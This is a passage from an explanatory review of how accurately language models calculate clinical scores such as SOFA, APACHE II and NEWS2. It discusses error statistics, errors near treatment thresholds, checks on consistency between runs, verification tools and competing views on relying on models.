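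Changing the scorer can also raise or lower scores overall. *The use of intensive care information systems alters outcome prediction* compared manual charting with automatic recording for the same 50 patients. The automatic system picked up more abnormal values, and predicted mortality rose by 15% with APACHE II and 25% with SAPS II. A treatment threshold that doctors chose using hand-charted scores would therefore include more patients under automatic charting, even if the software made no mistakes.

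### Why a correlation of 0.96 isn't enough

The 2024 chatbot study by Saner and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a summary statistic can hide errors. For the ten invented patients, the results table gives a correlation of 0.96 between ChatGPT's totals and the true ones, though the abstract says 0.92. The median subscores look much less impressive:

| Median points | True | ChatGPT | Bard |
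|---|---|---|---|
| Central nervous system | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Cardiovascular | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Respiration | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Coagulation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

ChatGPT tended to give too few cardiovascular points and too many respiratory points, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. Bard's median for the nervous system was above 4, the highest subscore the table allows, so at least half of those subscores were impossible. Its median total was still the same as ChatGPT's.

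The ICC is stricter than correlation because it also penalises a constant offset, but it can still be high when many totals are wrong. In simplified form, it is

ICC = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true scores between patients and E is the variance of the errors. If patients' totals have a standard deviation of 4 and the errors one of 1.4, the ICC is 16 / (16 + 2) ≈ 0.89. On a ward where patients are more alike, with a standard deviation of 2, the same errors give 4 / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.67. This is how the physicians who got 47% of their SOFA totals wrong could have an ICC of 0.889.

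The ICC of 0.94 that Saner and colleagues report describes the average of four sets of scores, the true ones and those of all three chatbots, so it isn't a measure of ChatGPT alone. Their figure for a single set is 0.78. A doctor would learn more from the share of totals that were exactly right, the size and direction of the errors, and the number of patients whose scores fell on the wrong side of a threshold.

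### Who would notice a wrong score?

One way to look for errors is to run the model several times and compare the answers. The best recent figures on agreement between runs are for treatment decisions, not scores. In *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, the rate at which repeated runs agreed on all four parts of an answer ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 85% for the most consistent model. A SOFA total leaves less room for interpretation than a treatment decision, so it may vary less.

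Physicians don't always score charts consistently either. In *Intra-observer variability in APACHE II scoring*, 14 physicians scored the same 11 charts twice, about four months apart, and their scores varied by around 15%.

Disagreement between runs can help identify scores that a person should check. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that ran each case five times and kept only the cases with very similar answers. It was right in 98.9% of the cases it kept, but these made up only 49% of the total, so a person would have to handle about half the cases. With ten runs, accuracy on the kept cases rose to 99.6%, and the share kept fell to 46%.

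Running the model several times and checking whether the totals agree catches random errors but not errors the model makes every time. Suppose a model gets 10% of totals wrong, half because of random misreadings and half because it uses an outdated rule table. Repeated runs would expose most of the misreadings. The outdated table would produce the same wrong total on every run, and the agreement would make that total look more trustworthy.

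A model's stated confidence is a weaker signal. In the colorectal cancer study, using stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80 for six of the models. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the data couldn't rule out 0.5 for three of the six.

Some errors make an answer contradict itself, and software can easily catch these. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested eleven models on SCORE2, which estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. Each model gave a percentage and a risk category. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its percentage in only 15 of 40 cases, and GPT-4o's in 30 of 40. When the researchers recalculated the category by rule, GPT-4o's agreement with the correct categories rose from 0.61 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

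Clinicians may not catch a wrong score. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) cites a growing body of research in which physicians often miss errors in AI-generated medical information. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Neither article is about scores, which are easier to check than a diagnosis because the inputs are in the chart. Still, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch wrong totals should measure how often they do, for example by planting a few errors.

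Clifton and colleagues found that when ward staff wrongly recorded a score high enough for an alert, the next set of readings justified an alert 15% of the time, compared with 4% after a correct score that called for no alert. Staff may have seen that the patient was getting worse before the vital signs showed it. This gives some reason for optimism, because a doctor at the bedside could similarly notice that a SOFA total of 3 doesn't fit a gravely ill patient. But they would be much less likely to notice a 6 that should have been a 7.

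### One point at a threshold

A small error in NEWS2, the early warning score used in British hospitals, matters when it moves a patient into a different risk category. For a patient with suspected sepsis, a total of 7 or more suggests a high risk of severe illness or death, according to the consultation draft of *Suspected sepsis* (2023) by NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Under NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis*, hospitals should give high-risk patients antibiotics within an hour of calculating the score. A total of 5 or 6 means moderate risk in the hospital guideline *Sepsis identification and management*, and NICE then allows up to three hours.

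Suppose a patient breathes 25 times a minute, which is worth 3 points, and the model reads 24, which is worth 2.

| Points from other measurements | True total | Model's total | Time limit for antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | three hours either way |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | three hours instead of one |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | one hour either way |

The model makes the same mistake in each row, but only the patient in the middle row could get antibiotics two hours late because of it. Similarly, a small error in SOFA changes the sepsis label only when the rise in the score is close to the cutoff. The 75-year-old man's total rose from 5 to 9, so a one-point error on either day wouldn't have changed his label. If it had risen from 5 to 7, missing one point on the second day would have removed the label.

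Booth and colleagues estimated how often errors in APACHE II scoring would misclassify patients, because a total of 25 or more had become a criterion for giving drotrecogin alfa, a sepsis drug. They assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution and tried several standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 6 points, which they had seen in one of their cases, a patient whose true total is 15 has about a 5% chance of scoring 25 or more, and a patient whose true total is 24 has a 43% chance. They then applied the error rates to a registry of 5,253 patients with severe sepsis. The half with totals between 17 and 28 would contain 70% to 85% of the misclassified patients.

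They concluded that APACHE II shouldn't decide an individual's treatment by itself. Most of the team worked for Eli Lilly, which ran a large trial of the drug and so had a commercial interest in how strictly doctors applied the cutoff. But the 2010 exercise with practitioners had nearly the same error rate and led to the same conclusion.

Those calculations assume that errors are equally common at every score. If errors are more common near the threshold, they do more harm at the same overall accuracy. Suppose 15% of patients have a true NEWS2 total of 6 or 7, a model scores 90% of all patients correctly, and every error is one point, equally likely to be too high or too low.

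- If errors are spread evenly, 10% of the patients at 6 or 7 get a wrong total, and half of those cross the threshold. That is 0.75% of all patients.
- If 40% of the patients at 6 or 7 get a wrong total, and fewer than 5% of the others do, 3% of all patients cross it.

Both models are 90% accurate, but one puts four times as many patients in the wrong category at this threshold.

There is some evidence that human scoring errors cluster when a patient first becomes unstable. On the Oxford ward, staff wrongly scored 3% of the sets of readings within a run of zero scores, and 55% of the first sets after such a run ended. Part of this difference is expected, because five normal readings are easy to score as 0. But 55% is also about twice the error rate for stable patients with a score above zero (28%). Staff failed to record an alerting score for a third of the sets that should have had one.

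Models' errors might cluster in the same way, since very ill patients are probably harder for them too. Staniek and colleagues report accuracy for each subscore but not by distance from a threshold, which they could calculate from the answers they already have. A hospital running its own test could deliberately include many patients near the threshold, since a random sample might contain only a few dozen of them.

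If doctors use the score to estimate risk instead of to assign a category, a one-point error matters most where risk changes fastest with the score. A few points barely change the chance of dying at very low and very high APACHE II totals, but they change it a lot in the middle of the range. In Stockholm, Helleberg and colleagues found that one more SOFA point on the second day raised predicted mortality most at a total of 10.

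### What hospitals can use now

Many clinicians already have calculators that don't depend on a language model. MDCalc offers nearly 900, each reviewed by its clinical team, and says more than four in five US clinicians use it. In late 2025, it announced quality ratings for its tools (MDCalc, 2025). In November 2026, the Mayo Clinic's technology arm announced a product that puts 22 calculators and AI-based advice inside the patient record (Pennic, 2026).

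AI products are also starting to connect to patient records. In December 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers clinicians' questions, would connect to hospitals' records at no charge. A few months earlier, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) had described mistakes in OpenEvidence's answers about medicines, including a dangerously high dose.

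In November 2026, MDCalc launched CrossCover, a tool for checking clinical AI systems. According to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026), it sits between the clinician and the AI, removes patient identifiers from each question, and compares the answer with established medical evidence. This could catch a misquoted SOFA cutoff but not necessarily a misread urine output, because the correct number for that is in the patient's record, not in the medical literature.

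The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm, according to a 2024 policy that Ashoo quotes. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A calculator that displays its inputs and points seems to meet this condition more easily than a chatbot that gives only a total.

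### Never unaided

The evidence supports three views of how far to rely on models. The most cautious is that nobody should act on a score that a model has worked out by itself. Saner and colleagues hold a version of this view, despite their encouraging results. They want AI to support clinical judgement, not replace it, and they worry that doctors who stop scoring patients will lose the skill. Wang and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution. They show that a model can reach a correct-looking answer with the wrong formula, which may fail for the next patient.

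The weak point of this view is its reliance on a doctor's approval, which adds less safety than it appears to if doctors often miss errors in AI output. Doctors' own SOFA totals are also wrong about half the time. People who hold this view should change their minds if a model makes fewer errors than trained clinicians, both overall and near thresholds, when both score the same raw records and are judged against an independent expert standard. They should also reconsider if checking rarely catches the model's errors, though that might lead them to oppose using models at all.

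### Frontier models with the rule and tools

A more permissive view is that a current frontier model is good enough if it has the right rule table and can run code. Krohn-Grimberghe comes closest to supporting this view, with an estimate of 95–97% for GPT-5.2-Thinking, although the paper is about a benchmark, not treating patients. Newer models are probably better. Waiting for perfection could itself harm patients, since the human standard for SOFA is 53%.

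But the estimate comes from short notes and covers 55 calculators together, so it is weak evidence of how well a model finds the worst values in a day of intensive care records. On raw hospital tables, GPT models that wrote their own programs matched the SOFA reference 81% of the time on average. The most useful new evidence would be a test of how often a current model gets the exact SOFA total on several hundred raw records, scored by specialists who agreed on the rules beforehand. Accuracy in the high nineties, with no cluster of errors at the cutoffs, would strongly support relying on a model that has the rule table and a code interpreter. If the model kept missing entries in long records, those tools clearly wouldn't be enough.

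### The model reads, code decides

The third view is that the model can find the inputs, but tested code should work out the points, the total and the category. Vera Zúñiga's bounds algorithm and the calculators of Zhong and colleagues both work this way. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, by researchers at Stanford, justifies this by noting that doctors use validated calculators instead of doing the sums in their heads. The SCORE2 results also support it, since a simple rule removed most of the disagreement over categories.

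The main advantage of calculating the score with code is that errors are easier to notice, because a programmer can test the code once and a clinician has only a short list of inputs to check. The code also uses the same version of the score every time, whereas a model might choose a different version from one day to the next.

However, misread inputs remain a problem, and so do faults in the code, as Harrison's ventilated patients show. The difference from the permissive view is also shrinking, because a frontier model that calls a tested calculator already leaves the arithmetic to code. The two sides still disagree about whether the model may choose the calculator, write its own or overrule the result. Supporters of fixed code would have reason to relax their position if programs written by models matched tested calculators patient by patient on the same inputs. They would have reason to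 stop using models to read the inputs as well if most of the errors that changed treatment came from inputs that ordinary software could have read directly.
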